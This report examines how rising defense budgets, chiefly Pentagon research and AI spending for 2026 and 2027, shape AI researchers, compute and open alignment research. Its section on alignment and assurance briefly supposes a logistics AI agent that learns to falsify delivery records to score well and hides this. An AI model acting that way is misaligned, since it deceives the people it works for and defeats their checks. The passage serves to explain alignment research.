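# How rising defense budgets affect AI talent, compute and safety research

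## How military money reaches AI research

Rearmament is a sustained, large rise in military spending. The United States rearmed after 1950 and again after 2001, and since 2022 defense budgets have grown quickly in the United States, Europe and Asia. Some of this money goes to artificial intelligence (AI). AI research depends on a fairly small number of trained people and on compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI models. A government that spends more on military AI draws on the same people and compute as universities and companies, but it may also increase the supply of both by training students or giving chipmakers a reason to build more.

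The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) accounted for half of all federal research and development funding in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Very little of the department's share pays for what a university scientist would call research.

### The stages of defense research

The research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) part of the defense budget funds new military technology. A separate part, procurement, funds the purchase of finished equipment. For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the administration requested $343.7 billion for RDT&E and $413.1 billion for procurement out of a total of $1.45 trillion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026).

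The Pentagon divides its research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) budget by the kind of work and gives each kind a code. Suppose the Army wants drones that recognize vehicles. A mathematician who studies why image-recognition programs misjudge unfamiliar pictures is doing basic research (6.1). A team that looks for better ways to recognize vehicles in bad weather, with no particular drone in mind, is doing applied research (6.2). Engineers then put the software on a test aircraft (6.3), build a prototype and fly it in realistic conditions (6.4), and prepare a chosen design for production (6.5). Once the drone is in service, developing new software for it comes under operational system development (6.7), and buying more drones comes under procurement.

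The stages in the table follow the Pentagon's definitions, which MITRE's *Budget Activity Codes* sets out. The amounts come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the line-by-line list that goes to Congress with the budget.

| Stage | What it pays for | 2026 total ($bn) | 2027 request ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research (6.1) | Study of fundamentals, with no product in mind | 2.40 | 2.14 |
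| Applied research (6.2) | Ways to meet a general military need, short of designing a system | 7.94 | 6.09 |
| Advanced technology development (6.3) | Components and subsystems for field experiments and simulated tests | 17.48 | 17.44 |
| Component development and prototypes (6.4) | Prototypes in realistic operating conditions | 42.38 | 103.81 |
| System development and demonstration (6.5) | Engineering of a chosen system before full production | 36.46 | 48.32 |
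| Management support (6.6) | Test ranges, laboratory upkeep, studies | 11.97 | 13.62 |
| Operational system development (6.7) | Upgrades to systems in service or cleared for production | 69.05 | 132.75 |
| Software pilot programs (6.8) | Software and digital services | 1.62 | 1.99 |
| Golden Dome fund | A missile-defense program with its own account | 21.10 | 17.52 |
| All RDT&E | | 210.39 | 343.69 |

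RDT&E as a whole would grow by 63% in one year, while basic research would fall by 11% and applied research by 23%. Basic and applied research together made up about 5% of RDT&E in 2026, so even a deep cut to them hardly changes the total, but a single late-stage item can change it a lot. The request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office for autonomous systems, rises from $0.2 billion to $54.6 billion, which accounts for nearly nine tenths of the growth in prototypes.

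Analysts who spoke to Aerospace America about the Air Force and Space Force budgets disagreed about why the administration would cut early research while requesting so much money overall. Carlton Haelig of the Center for a New American Security thought that many next-generation programs were ready for the Air Force to start fielding. Travis Sharp of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments doubted this because research is normally a continuous stream of projects rather than a single batch that matures together. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute pointed to the type of funding. Congress grants discretionary funding every year, but $350 billion of the request is mandatory funding, which Congress would grant in a separate law through the budget process called reconciliation. Harrison thought the Pentagon was looking for places to put that money.

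The line items support Harrison's account of where the growth went. The Department of War requested $60 billion in mandatory money for prototypes, $46 billion for operational system development, and none for basic or applied research. But the mandatory money does not explain the cuts to early research. Without it, RDT&E still rises by about half and early research still falls. The University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request* (2026), which compares the request with regular 2026 appropriations, puts the reductions at $207 million for basic research and $1.07 billion for applied research. Sharp found the reduction surprising and said that basic research cannot absorb money quickly, but that this is a reason to hold its funding steady.

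A budget request also does not determine how much money reaches laboratories, or when. A year earlier, the Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-1 FY 2026 President's Budget* (2025) had proposed a similar drop in basic research, from $2.47 billion to $2.27 billion. The AAU, an association of research universities, thanked Congress for staving off large cuts, and the 2026 figure came out at $2.40 billion. After Congress acts, the Pentagon still has to sign contracts. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained that the Pentagon had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after the law passed.

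Some spending under the RDT&E heading does not count as research and development elsewhere in government. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, the federal statistics agency for science, has excluded operational system development and the software pilots since 2016, according to its *Federal Funds for Research and Development* (2026). Those two stages make up 39% of the 2027 request, so a 63% rise in "defense R&D" does not mean a boom for scientists.

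### Four routes from a budget to AI research

Military funders can change AI research by hiring people, buying compute, choosing which questions to fund, and limiting who may know the results.

Hiring is the most direct of these. The Pentagon employs researchers itself, and its contractors employ many more, whose salaries can rise with a new contract. The Pentagon also supports people before they have jobs, through the National Defense Education Program, for which the Department of War requested $165 million in 2027. The program funds science and engineering education, including scholarships for students who agree to work for the Pentagon after they graduate. A machine learning student who accepts one may spend the first years of a career in a military laboratory. Without the scholarship, the student might have gone to a company or never studied the subject.

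The High Performance Computing Modernization Program, with a budget request of $215 million for 2027, supplies supercomputers to military laboratories and test centers. A chip can do only one job at a time, and time on these machines goes to military problems. Buying them leaves less computing for others only if the manufacturer cannot make more chips to meet the order.

Grants and contracts influence which questions researchers study. In 2026 the Army had $17 million for basic research in AI and machine learning. For 2027 that budget line is empty, as are the matching lines for applied research and advanced technology. The Army may have moved the work under other headings, so the empty lines are only weak evidence of a cut. Its spending on advanced technology against small drones would rise from $8 million to $157 million. A computer vision group that depends on Army money can tell from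 such figures which proposals are likely to succeed.

Military money reaches universities mainly through the early stages of research. They received about 45% of the Pentagon's basic research money in 2025, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Preliminary federal obligations for basic research, by agency and performer*. But Gowder, writing for the innovation-policy group SSTI, put the Pentagon's share of federal science and engineering money for universities at 11% in 2024, behind the health department at 59% and the National Science Foundation at 15%.

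The remaining way military money affects AI research is through secrecy. By law, only people with a government security clearance and a need to know can see classified information. Classified programs make up $58.7 billion of the 2027 RDT&E request, up from $37.2 billion in 2026. Their share of RDT&E has stayed at about 17%, so secret work has grown roughly in step with the rest of the budget. An engineer on a classified program who finds a better way to test an AI system generally cannot publish it, and a researcher outside the program may spend a year rediscovering it. Most university work is unaffected, because US policy leaves fundamental research (research whose results scientists ordinarily publish) unrestricted unless the government classifies it.

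### Crowding out, crowding in and spillover

Public spending can reduce other research by taking its people, equipment or money, which economists call crowding out. If a contractor hires two of a university's five machine learning professors and nobody replaces them, military spending has crowded out the work they would have done there. Public spending can also increase other research by lowering its cost or raising its return. This is called crowding in. For example, a startup may raise private money to develop software that it expects the Pentagon to buy.

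There are signs of private money moving in this direction, but crowding in depends on how the government spends as well as on how much. Defense One's *Budget would cut Pentagon research by one-third. Can industry compensate?* (2026) reported that venture capital for new defense companies was rising steadily, and that technology companies selling to both civilian and military customers spend more of their own money on research than traditional defense contractors do. It quoted Kurt Freshley, an executive at the technology company Valinor, who warned that a bigger budget helps new companies only if the purchasing rules let them compete. The Senate Appropriations Committee was also worried about one-time money, because companies invest in research when they can count on future orders.

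A spillover is a benefit of research to people who did not pay for it. Spillovers run both ways between civilian and military science. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of atomic physics research that civilian agencies paid for and that led to the atomic clock. Satellite navigation now depends on that clock, for armies and motorists alike. Secrecy matters so much because it blocks spillovers. Only the owner of a classified result benefits from it, even if it is as good as a published one.

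AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. A program that summarizes claims for an insurer can also summarize reports for an intelligence officer. Counting "military" and "civilian" researchers is therefore misleading, since a method developed on a Pentagon grant may come into general use, and one developed at a consumer software company may end up in a weapon.

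### Alignment research and assurance

"AI safety" covers two kinds of work that military funders are likely to treat differently. The first is assurance, which means testing and evidence that a system works as specified in its intended use. Suppose an army trains an image classifier to tell trucks from tanks, and it does well in clear weather but fails in fog. The classifier was trained for the right task, but it does not work as specified in some of the conditions where soldiers will use it. The army can test it in fog, measure the error rate, retrain it or forbid its use on foggy days. Assurance is the main safety concern of military buyers, who have to decide whether to field equipment.

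A supply office might ask a capable AI agent, a program that plans and carries out long tasks by itself, to reduce late deliveries. If the agent earned a high score in training whenever the records showed fewer delays, it could learn to alter the records. Such an agent would perceive and plan well but pursue an aim its users did not intend, and a more capable version would be better at hiding this. Alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do.

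Assurance and alignment research overlap. Both need good tests, and a method for finding out what a network has learned could help with both the tank and the supply office. But an ordinary acceptance test may miss the agent's fault, because it relies on the same records that the agent has learned to alter. So a rise in Pentagon spending on assurance does not prove that alignment research has grown. It is even weaker evidence of growth in open alignment research, where researchers publish their methods and results so that outsiders can check and reuse them.

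### The counterfactual question

What would the same people, chips and money have done otherwise? Any claim about the effect of rearmament on AI depends on the answer.

When a researcher leaves for a military contractor, the effect on open alignment research depends on what she would have done otherwise. It loses her work if she would have stayed at a university and published on alignment, but loses nothing if she would have gone to an advertising company. If a defense scholarship brought her into the field in the first place, it may gain from her later. Her employment record would look the same in all three cases. The same difficulty applies to chips and money, since a dollar that Congress does not spend on defense might go to civilian science, to something else or back to taxpayers.

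The effects of military spending on AI research are easy to confuse with those of civilian cuts. In its 2027 budget request, the White House proposed raising defense spending while cutting the National Science Foundation by 54%, with substantial reductions to its AI programs (Agarwal, *White House Once Again Proposes Massive Cuts to Scientific Research and Education*). If Congress agreed and university AI research then shrank, the loss of civilian grants could explain the decline even if military money drew no researchers away. Proposing both changes in the same document does not establish that the defense increase caused the civilian cut.

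Commercial demand is the main rival to military spending as an explanation for any change in AI. The frontier labs, companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that train the most capable models, hire from the same small pool of people, buy the same chips and have their own reasons to keep results private. Even in peacetime, a commercial boom would draw professors away from universities, raise the price of computing and keep some papers from being published. Evidence that rearmament caused a change therefore has to show something that commercial demand would not have caused anyway, such as a larger change in the fields or places that received military money.

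No study has directly measured the effect of rearmament on alignment research, and the available kinds of evidence differ greatly in how well they show what would have happened without the spending. Budget documents show what a government plans to buy and at which stage, but not what the purchase displaces. Economic theory can identify the conditions for crowding out, above all a supply of researchers or chips that cannot grow quickly, but not whether those conditions hold. Statistical studies come closest to a measurement because they compare firms, industries or countries whose military research money rose with others whose money did not, though mostly in older technologies than AI. Histories of earlier booms can trace how military money changed a field, but they cannot compare the Cold War with a version of it without the spending. Secrecy offers something closer to an experiment because,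 when a government restricts some inventions but not similar ones, the unrestricted ones suggest what would have happened to the others.

Evidence about AI itself is more recent and mostly weaker at establishing cause. Surveys record what researchers say they would do if offered military work, which may differ from what they do. Company records can show the date of a contract or policy change, but seldom which projects lost staff or computing time. Counts of grants and papers can show whether open alignment research is growing, but they cannot by themselves show why, and they miss work that was finished but not published.

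## What the 2026 and 2027 defense budgets pay for

In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for national defense in fiscal year 2027. It put nearly all of the new money for AI into the part of the request that needed a separate reconciliation law. By early December Congress had passed neither that law nor a full-year budget for the Pentagon, so most of the large AI figures in circulation are requests. Congress grants money by law through an appropriation. The Pentagon then obligates the money by signing a contract or awarding a grant, which can happen a year or more after the appropriation.

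### How much the budget would grow

The White House's *Rebuilding Our Military Fact Sheet* (2026) divides the request into $1.15 trillion in discretionary and $350 billion in mandatory funding. The Pentagon would receive $1.45 trillion, and much of the rest would go to nuclear weapons programs at the Department of Energy. The fact sheet lists the Pentagon's increase over 2026 as 44%, but Jules Hurst, who is in charge of the Pentagon's budget, told reporters it was 42%, according to the defense publisher Janes.

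Both percentages include the $350 billion and are measured against a 2026 total of about $1 trillion, which included money from the July 2025 reconciliation law. If Congress passed only the discretionary request, in full, the Pentagon's budget would grow by 8% or 9%.

The choice of baseline matters even more for research. The Department of War's line-by-line list shows a 2026 total of $210.4 billion for RDT&E. Congress provided $144.9 billion of this through regular appropriations, and the Pentagon planned to spend the other $65.5 billion from the 2025 reconciliation law. The discretionary request for 2027 is $218.8 billion, which is 51% more than the regular 2026 appropriation but only 4% more than the 2026 total. Without a new reconciliation law, most of the 51% increase would replace one-time money with regular funding.

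### The AI lines

The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists the main AI items under "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy," which accounts for $102.5 billion of the $350 billion. The table shows these items next to the discretionary funding in the same budget lines.

| Item, 2027 request | Discretionary ($bn) | Mandatory ($bn) | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | 1.0 | 53.6 | Drones, defenses against drones, and the logistics and software to run them |
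| Sovereign AI Infrastructure, including AI Arsenal | none for AI Arsenal | 46.0 | Data centers, AI chips and their operation |
| AI-Enabled Deterrence | 0.03 | 2.4 | Classified |
| Alpha-1, including the AI "pace-setting projects" | 1.0 | 0.5 | AI for cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance |

News reports put the cost of the Pentagon's AI computing plan at either $29.5 billion or $46 billion. The smaller figure is for AI Arsenal, which is what the Office of the Secretary would spend on buildings and chips. The larger figure adds $4.2 billion for equipment and $12.3 billion for operation and maintenance at the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's networks. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, calls the $46 billion a multi-year effort, but the administration requested all of it in the 2027 budget. MeriTalk's $58.5 billion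 total for AI and joint command and control includes the $46 billion.

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's money is listed under RDT&E as prototypes, but only a small part of it would pay for anything resembling AI research. The plan would spend $16.9 billion on unmanned aircraft, vessels and vehicles, $14.4 billion on protecting more than 250 sites against drones, and $13.5 billion on a supply network with leased sites and thousands of container platforms. Training operators and holding exercises would take $4.3 billion. The remaining $4.5 billion would go to "collaborative autonomy," the software and interfaces that let many machines work together. An AI researcher who joined the program would most likely work on this item, which is 8% of the mandatory money but about twice the Pentagon's entire request for basic research.

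Alpha-1 is much smaller than the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, but it depends less on reconciliation. Its budget grew from $49 million in 2025 to $646 million in 2026, and two thirds of the $1.5 billion requested for 2027 is discretionary. If Congress gives the Pentagon only a regular budget, Alpha-1 is the better guide to the growth of military AI.

The public documents explain the largest items in a few paragraphs, and sometimes less. CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* reports that about 70% of the reconciliation money would go to accounts that the Office of the Secretary controls, with little public detail. This gives the office a good deal of freedom and makes oversight harder for Congress. It also limits what anyone can infer about research, because a $2.4 billion line item with secret contents could fund hundreds of AI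 scientists or almost none.

Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* attributes $90 billion of AI contract spending to the Defense Department. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* puts the potential value of all federal AI contracts at $91.8 billion, up from $4.6 billion. The two figures are so close that the $90 billion is almost certainly potential value too. A contract's potential value is the most the government could pay if it used every option, and actual payments may be a small fraction of that.

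### The cuts to early research

The Pentagon's 2027 request for basic research (6.1) is $2.145 billion. According to the Department of War's list, Congress provided $2.352 billion for 2026 through regular appropriations, and the Pentagon added $50 million from the 2025 reconciliation law. The proposed cut is therefore $207 million (9%) from regular appropriations, or $257 million (11%) from the 2026 total. Published figures for the cut range from $0.2 billion to $3.7 billion, but the highest cannot be right because it exceeds the entire 2026 basic research budget of $2.4 billion.

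The fall looks much larger when measured from 2025, at $538 million, because the 2025 figure includes a $326 million entry called "Defense-Wide Resources" that has no counterpart in the following years. Without that entry, basic research funding was nearly level between 2025 and 2026.

The choice of baseline makes a bigger difference for applied research (6.2), where the cut is $1.07 billion against the regular 2026 appropriation and $1.85 billion against the 2026 total.

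Some of the disagreement probably comes from a third category, advanced technology development, which the Pentagon often groups with basic and applied research as "science and technology." According to MeriTalk, the 2027 request for the whole group is $25.7 billion, which is 8% less than the 2026 total but 19% more than the regular 2026 appropriation. A newspaper could therefore correctly report either a cut or an increase. Basic and applied research fall by both measures, so advanced technology development accounts for all of the increase.

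The Army would bear most of the cut to basic research. Its basic research budget would fall by 29% and its applied research budget by 40%. University Research Initiatives, an Army program that funds academic projects, would drop from $105 million to $63 million. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious research by universities and companies, would gain 5% overall and 8% in basic research. Under this request, a university machine learning group with an Army grant would have good reason to look for another sponsor, while a similar group funded by DARPA would face little risk.

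One increase relevant to assurance is in the program for test and evaluation science and technology, which develops ways of testing new weapons. Its budget would grow from $1.7 billion in 2026 to $3.8 billion in 2027, all of it discretionary. That is more than the Pentagon would spend on all of its basic research. The list does not separate AI from missiles, aircraft and everything else the military has to test. Some of the methods might help to evaluate AI systems, but a test range for fast missiles would not.

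The National Science Foundation (NSF) faces a proposed cut of more than half. Congress gave it $8.75 billion for 2026, so the cut would remove well over $4 billion, compared with about $2.1 billion from the Pentagon's basic and applied research combined. The NSF cut is therefore a greater threat than the Pentagon cuts to a university department that relies on grants from both.

### What Congress did with the request

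Two kinds of law affect a defense budget, and news reports often confuse them. An authorization act sets policy and recommends amounts, while an appropriations act supplies the money. In July, McDaniel (2026) reported in *House passes Pentagon funding bill and a blueprint to unlock new dollars* that the House had approved more than $1 trillion for the Pentagon. But a month later, CSIS listed the House's defense appropriations bill as passed only in committee, and the authorization act as passed by the full House in July. The July vote therefore probably supplied no money.

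The size of the regular budget met little resistance. By August, three of the four defense committees had released bills that kept to the $1.1 trillion discretionary request, and none included the $350 billion (McDougal, 2026, *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans*). The House appropriators' bill came to $1.072 trillion.

Reconciliation allows the Senate to pass a spending law with a simple majority, but both chambers must first agree on a budget resolution. In July the House adopted one by a margin of two votes, with $60 billion for defense, about a sixth of what the administration wanted. The Senate did not vote on a resolution before the November elections (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*). Some senators feared that the bill would hurt Republicans at the polls, and others thought $60 billion was too little.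 Budget hawks objected that nothing offset the cost.

After the Democrats won both chambers, President Trump urged Republicans to pass the full $350 billion before they lost control in January. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called that amount the minimum. But by then the full request was unlikely to pass, and some Pentagon officials were reportedly working with committees on a smaller budget, according to Rainey's *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (2026). A week later Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen," according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill as Rogers doubts $350B reconciliation* (2026).

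The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the last of its 2027 bills on November 16. According to its summary, *Defense, 2027*, the defense bill tries to keep part of the mandatory request by moving nearly $69 billion of it into discretionary funding. This includes $40.6 billion for munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter and $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's drone program, about a twentieth of the program's mandatory request. At most about $10 billion remains for everything else in the mandatory request, so the bill could not pay for AI Arsenal at the size requested.

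Even within a record defense budget, more money for one military program can mean less for another. The Senate Appropriations Committee put $92 billion more than the discretionary request into munitions, drones and other priorities. Its total is almost exactly equal to the president's request for the same bill, so it must have taken that money from elsewhere in the defense budget. Its RDT&E figure is $203 billion, lower than the $218.8 billion that the administration requested in discretionary funds.

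In June the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, raised the possibility of a similar exchange. He said that if reconciliation failed, the department would consider giving up some expensive traditional weapons to buy more cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026). In September Breaking Defense (2026) called the decision to put the drone group, munitions and Golden Dome into the reconciliation request a strategic bet. If reconciliation failed, the autonomy program would shrink but not necessarily end. The White House had also asked in June for a supplemental appropriation, mainly for the war with Iran. That request included almost $12 billion for items ranging from drones to advanced computing, but CSIS judged it unlikely to pass.

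The government has been running on a stopgap law, which continues the previous year's funding. In early September the House passed the version that lasts until December 11 (Heckman, 2026, *House defers potential shutdown with a stopgap spending bill*). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), a proposal drafted for the second week of December, would extend the stopgap to March 19, 2027. The proposal includes full-year budgets for Congress, military construction and veterans, but would leave the Pentagon's main budget and the NSF on the stopgap.

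A stopgap funding law affects AI research in almost the opposite way from the administration's request. Under a stopgap, the Pentagon cannot start new programs without a special exception, and money from an earlier reconciliation law does not continue. AI Arsenal is new and had no regular funding in 2026, so it receives nothing. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group also receives nothing new, because its $226 million for 2026 came entirely from the 2025 reconciliation law. Basic and applied research keep their regular 2026 funding. So do the three Army lines for AI and machine learning that the administration wanted to cut to zero, which total $68 million and range from basic research to advanced technology development. The NSF also avoids its cut for now, although an agency that expects a cut can slow its grants while the money is still available.

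Congress had resisted the same cuts a year earlier. For 2026 the White House proposed cutting the NSF's budget by more than half, but Congress cut it by only about 3%. As the previous section showed, Congress also restored most of the money the White House wanted to cut from the Pentagon's basic research. The 2027 request may therefore be a poor guide to what laboratories will receive.

There is less evidence of what the Pentagon has actually spent. The department was slow to commit its money from the 2025 reconciliation law, and the R-1 list's 2026 figures for that law are only a spending plan. Some of the AI hiring and buying that budget reports attribute to 2026 may therefore happen in 2027 or later, when it will be hard to distinguish from the effects of the next budget.

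### AI Arsenal and the supply of chips

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. Military offices have bought GPUs in small, separate clusters as they needed them, which the Pentagon now considers wasteful. The Department of War's *Defense-Wide Justification Book Volume 1 of 2* (2026) describes AI Arsenal as a plan to build data centers at several sites at the same time and fill them with an initial fleet of GPUs and AI supercomputers. The buildings would be hardened, or protected against attack, and would meet the standard for a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, a space designed to keep outsiders from entering or listening in.

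The wider $46 billion program would add regional centers near military commands, inside and outside the continental United States, and small centers in containers for use in the field. Contractors would own and run parts of it, but the Pentagon emphasizes government ownership. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* quotes an official describing AI Arsenal as an investment in "foundational, government-owned AI infrastructure" that would also serve the rest of the federal government.

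Whether the government owns or rents a chip affects who can use it when the military does not need it. Suppose an intelligence office rents 1,000 GPUs from a cloud company for three months to train a model. When the lease ends, the company can rent the same chips to a university or a startup. If the government instead owns the chips and has installed them in a secure building, they stay there for the rest of their useful lives. Other cleared offices may use them, but outside researchers cannot, even when the chips are idle. Owning the chips gives the government control over sensitive data and means it does not have to compete for capacity in an emergency.

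If the military moves work from rented data centers into its own, the rented chips become available to other customers. How much this offsets the military's demand for chips depends on whether AI Arsenal replaces existing use or adds to it. The plan to build a "strategic training core" suggests that much of the demand would be new.

AI Arsenal is small compared with private investment. IBM cites a projection of $2.52 trillion for worldwide AI spending in 2026. AI Arsenal's $29.5 billion is a little over 1% of that, and the entire $46 billion is less than 2%. The worldwide figure is broad, so the capital budgets of companies that build data centers are a closer comparison. Amazon told investors in February 2026 that it expected to make about $200 billion of capital investments that year. AI Arsenal's funding would be about 15% of that, spread over several years of construction.

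A purchase of that size would be unlikely to cause a chip shortage by itself, but it could make an existing one worse. When factories for advanced chips and memory are already running at capacity, filling the Pentagon's order means delivering less to other customers, at least until the manufacturers expand. A rise in prices would first affect buyers such as a university group that rents a few dozen GPUs by the hour for alignment experiments, because it can't outbid most other buyers or sign contracts years ahead as the frontier labs can. The Pentagon might also avoid bidding altogether, because the Defense Production Act allows the government to require companies to fill certain defense orders before commercial ones. If officials used that power for GPUs, even a small order could delay deliveries to other customers.

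The same request includes money that could increase the supply of chips. It provides $23.6 billion for loans, purchase commitments and similar incentives under the Defense Production Act, for which microelectronics is one of several eligible industries. Another $20 billion would support lending by the Office of Strategic Capital, which the Department of War describes as a way to "crowd in private capital." None of this money is reserved for AI chips, and it also depends on reconciliation. Any new factories would take years to build, while GPU orders add to demand immediately. An existing program for trusted microelectronics would shrink from $549 million to $157 million.

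The regular budget does not include AI Arsenal's later costs. The Department of War plans to put no more than $438 million of regular money a year from 2028 to 2031 into the budget line that would fund it, and that line also covers other equipment. AI chips age quickly, so billions of dollars' worth of them would need replacing long before the buildings did. Unless Congress provides more money later, AI Arsenal looks like a single large purchase that would affect other buyers most while the Pentagon was filling the data centers.

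AI Arsenal has had almost no effect so far because Congress has not funded it. It could have made chips more expensive or harder to rent in 2026 only if suppliers acted in expectation of the order.

### Rearmament outside the United States

World military spending reached $2.72 trillion in 2024, up 9.4% from 2023 after inflation, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In June 2025, NATO members agreed to raise defense spending to 5% of national income by 2035, with 3.5% for armed forces and other core needs and up to 1.5% for related purposes such as infrastructure and protection against cyberattacks. Strengthening bridges could count toward the target, so we can't infer from the pledge alone how much money will go to research. Even the United States is well short of 5%. The Senate Appropriations Committee calculated that its 2027 bill, which it called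 the largest annual investment of its kind in real terms, would come to 3.22% of national income.

China announced a 2025 defense budget of 1.78 trillion yuan (about $245 billion), a 7.2% increase. SIPRI's estimates of China's military spending are considerably higher. China does not publish an itemized list of research programs like the Pentagon's R-1, so outsiders cannot use its budget to compare spending on early research and prototypes, or to find what it spends on AI.

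In Europe, changes to funding rules may affect university researchers sooner than growth in defense spending. Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research program, funds only projects that focus on civil applications, while a separate European Defence Fund pays for military research. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed a €175 billion successor to Horizon Europe for 2028 to 2034 that could also support dual-use work. A robotics group that now seeks grants for earthquake rescue research could then include the evacuation of wounded soldiers in the same proposal. This might change the group's research questions, partners and test data even without an increase in any defense budget.

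Some German universities have adopted "civil clauses," which commit them to research for peaceful purposes. A 2024 Bavarian law forbids these clauses at the state's universities. The law does not require any scientist to accept military money, but a university can no longer refuse it on behalf of all its staff. The decision therefore rests more with individual AI researchers in Bavaria or their laboratories.

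These European changes could reduce open alignment research if they draw civilian grants toward military problems, or increase it if defense partners pay for reliability work that universities remain free to publish. Which is more likely depends on the conditions attached to each grant and on whether the researchers who take the money would otherwise have worked on alignment, so it can't be determined from the size of the budgets.

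## What economic theory predicts when researchers and chips are scarce

A larger defense budget can increase the number of AI researchers, take them from other employers, or just raise their pay. The result depends on how fast the supply of researchers can grow and how readily civilian employers give them up. A simple supply and demand model describes how these two factors interact, for chips as well as researchers.

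### A model of the market for researchers

Suppose there are 1,000 AI researchers, all with civilian employers, and the Pentagon and its contractors want to hire 100 at any price. This new demand is a share *d* of current employment, here 10%. They have to offer higher pay, and other employers have to match it. Higher pay attracts people who would otherwise have done something else, and it leads civilian employers to cut some posts. Pay stops rising when the newcomers and the people leaving civilian research add up to 100.

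Economists describe these responses with elasticities. The supply elasticity *e* is the percentage by which the number of researchers grows when pay rises by 1%. The civilian demand elasticity *h* is the percentage by which civilian employment falls when pay rises by 1%. If pay rises by *p* percent, the newcomers are *ep* percent of the workforce and the people who leave civilian research are *hp* percent. Together they have to equal the new demand:

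*ep* + *hp* = *d*, so *p* = *d* / (*e* + *h*)

Civilian employment therefore falls by *hd* / (*e* + *h*), and the total number of researchers grows by *ed* / (*e* + *h*). These formulas are approximations that are most accurate for small changes.

If *e* is 0.2 and *h* is 0.8, pay rises by 10%. Civilian research loses 8% of its people, and the total grows by only 2%. Of the 100 people in the new defense jobs, 80 in effect come from civilian research. Spending on researchers' pay rises by about 12%, so measuring research by its cost would make its growth look six times as large as it was.

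When salaries rise, a safety group on a fixed grant can lose researchers even if the military doesn't try to recruit them. A grant of $2.2 million pays for 11 researchers at $200,000 each, but only 10 if salaries rise 10%, a loss of about 9%. This assumes that the whole grant goes to salaries and that the group has to match the market. Some people accept lower pay to work on alignment, which would make the loss smaller.

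All these numbers are illustrative, and the elasticities are round figures rather than estimates for AI. The result changes a great deal if supply responds quickly. The table compares the example with one in which *e* is 3.2 and everything else is the same.

| Effect of new defense demand equal to 10% of employment | Slow supply (*e* = 0.2) | Fast supply (*e* = 3.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | +10% | +2.5% |
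| Civilian researchers | −8% | −2% |
| All researchers | +2% | +8% |
| Researchers a fixed grant can pay for | −9% | −2.4% |

Civilian employers also differ in how they respond to higher pay, so groups with the least flexible budgets can shrink much more than the civilian average. A frontier lab that spends billions on compute may keep its researchers at almost any salary. If most employers behaved like this and *h* were 0.2, with slow supply, pay would rise by 25%. Civilian research as a whole would lose 5% of its people, but a group on a fixed grant could afford 20% fewer.

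### Evidence from scientists' pay

The best-known test of this argument is Goolsbee's 1998 paper, *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* He compared government research spending with the pay of scientists and engineers in the Current Population Survey, a survey of American households. The data ran from 1968 to 1994, according to *rerouting the pork barrel*, a column on the writer Virginia Postrel's website. Goolsbee found that the spending raised pay significantly, especially in occupations close to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering.

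During the defense buildup from 1980 to 1984, federal research spending grew by 11% as a share of national income. Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%, according to the economist Paul Romer's *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (2001). Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defense work, saw no such increase, which makes it less likely that a general rise in engineers' pay explains the result.

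Most research spending goes to salaries, so a study that measures research in dollars will count a pay rise as extra research. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of the effect of public research spending may be 30 to 50% too high for this reason. He also argued that government spending crowds out research at firms that receive no public money, because they have to pay the higher salaries too.

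Public money can increase research as well as researchers' pay. *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026), a review of two decades of studies, found that public support generally increases both private research and innovation. *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited* (Wolff and Reinthaler, 2008) found that subsidies increased business research spending by about 20% more than research employment, which suggests that part of the money went into pay.

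Goolsbee's percentages do not apply directly to AI. The *d* in the model is a share of all employment in the field, and the government accounted for a large part of demand for physicists and aeronautical engineers. Commercial companies dominate demand for AI researchers, so an 11% rise in military AI spending would be a much smaller shock to the field. But a program that hired mainly from a narrow specialty, such as testing autonomous agents, could still raise pay in that specialty.

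### How supply catches up

The main reply to the scarcity argument is that supply does not stay fixed. Economists have debated this since at least the 1950s. *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers* (Alchian, Arrow and Capron, 1958) examines in what sense a "shortage" of scientists can exist. An employer may complain of a shortage when it simply cannot hire at last year's salary.

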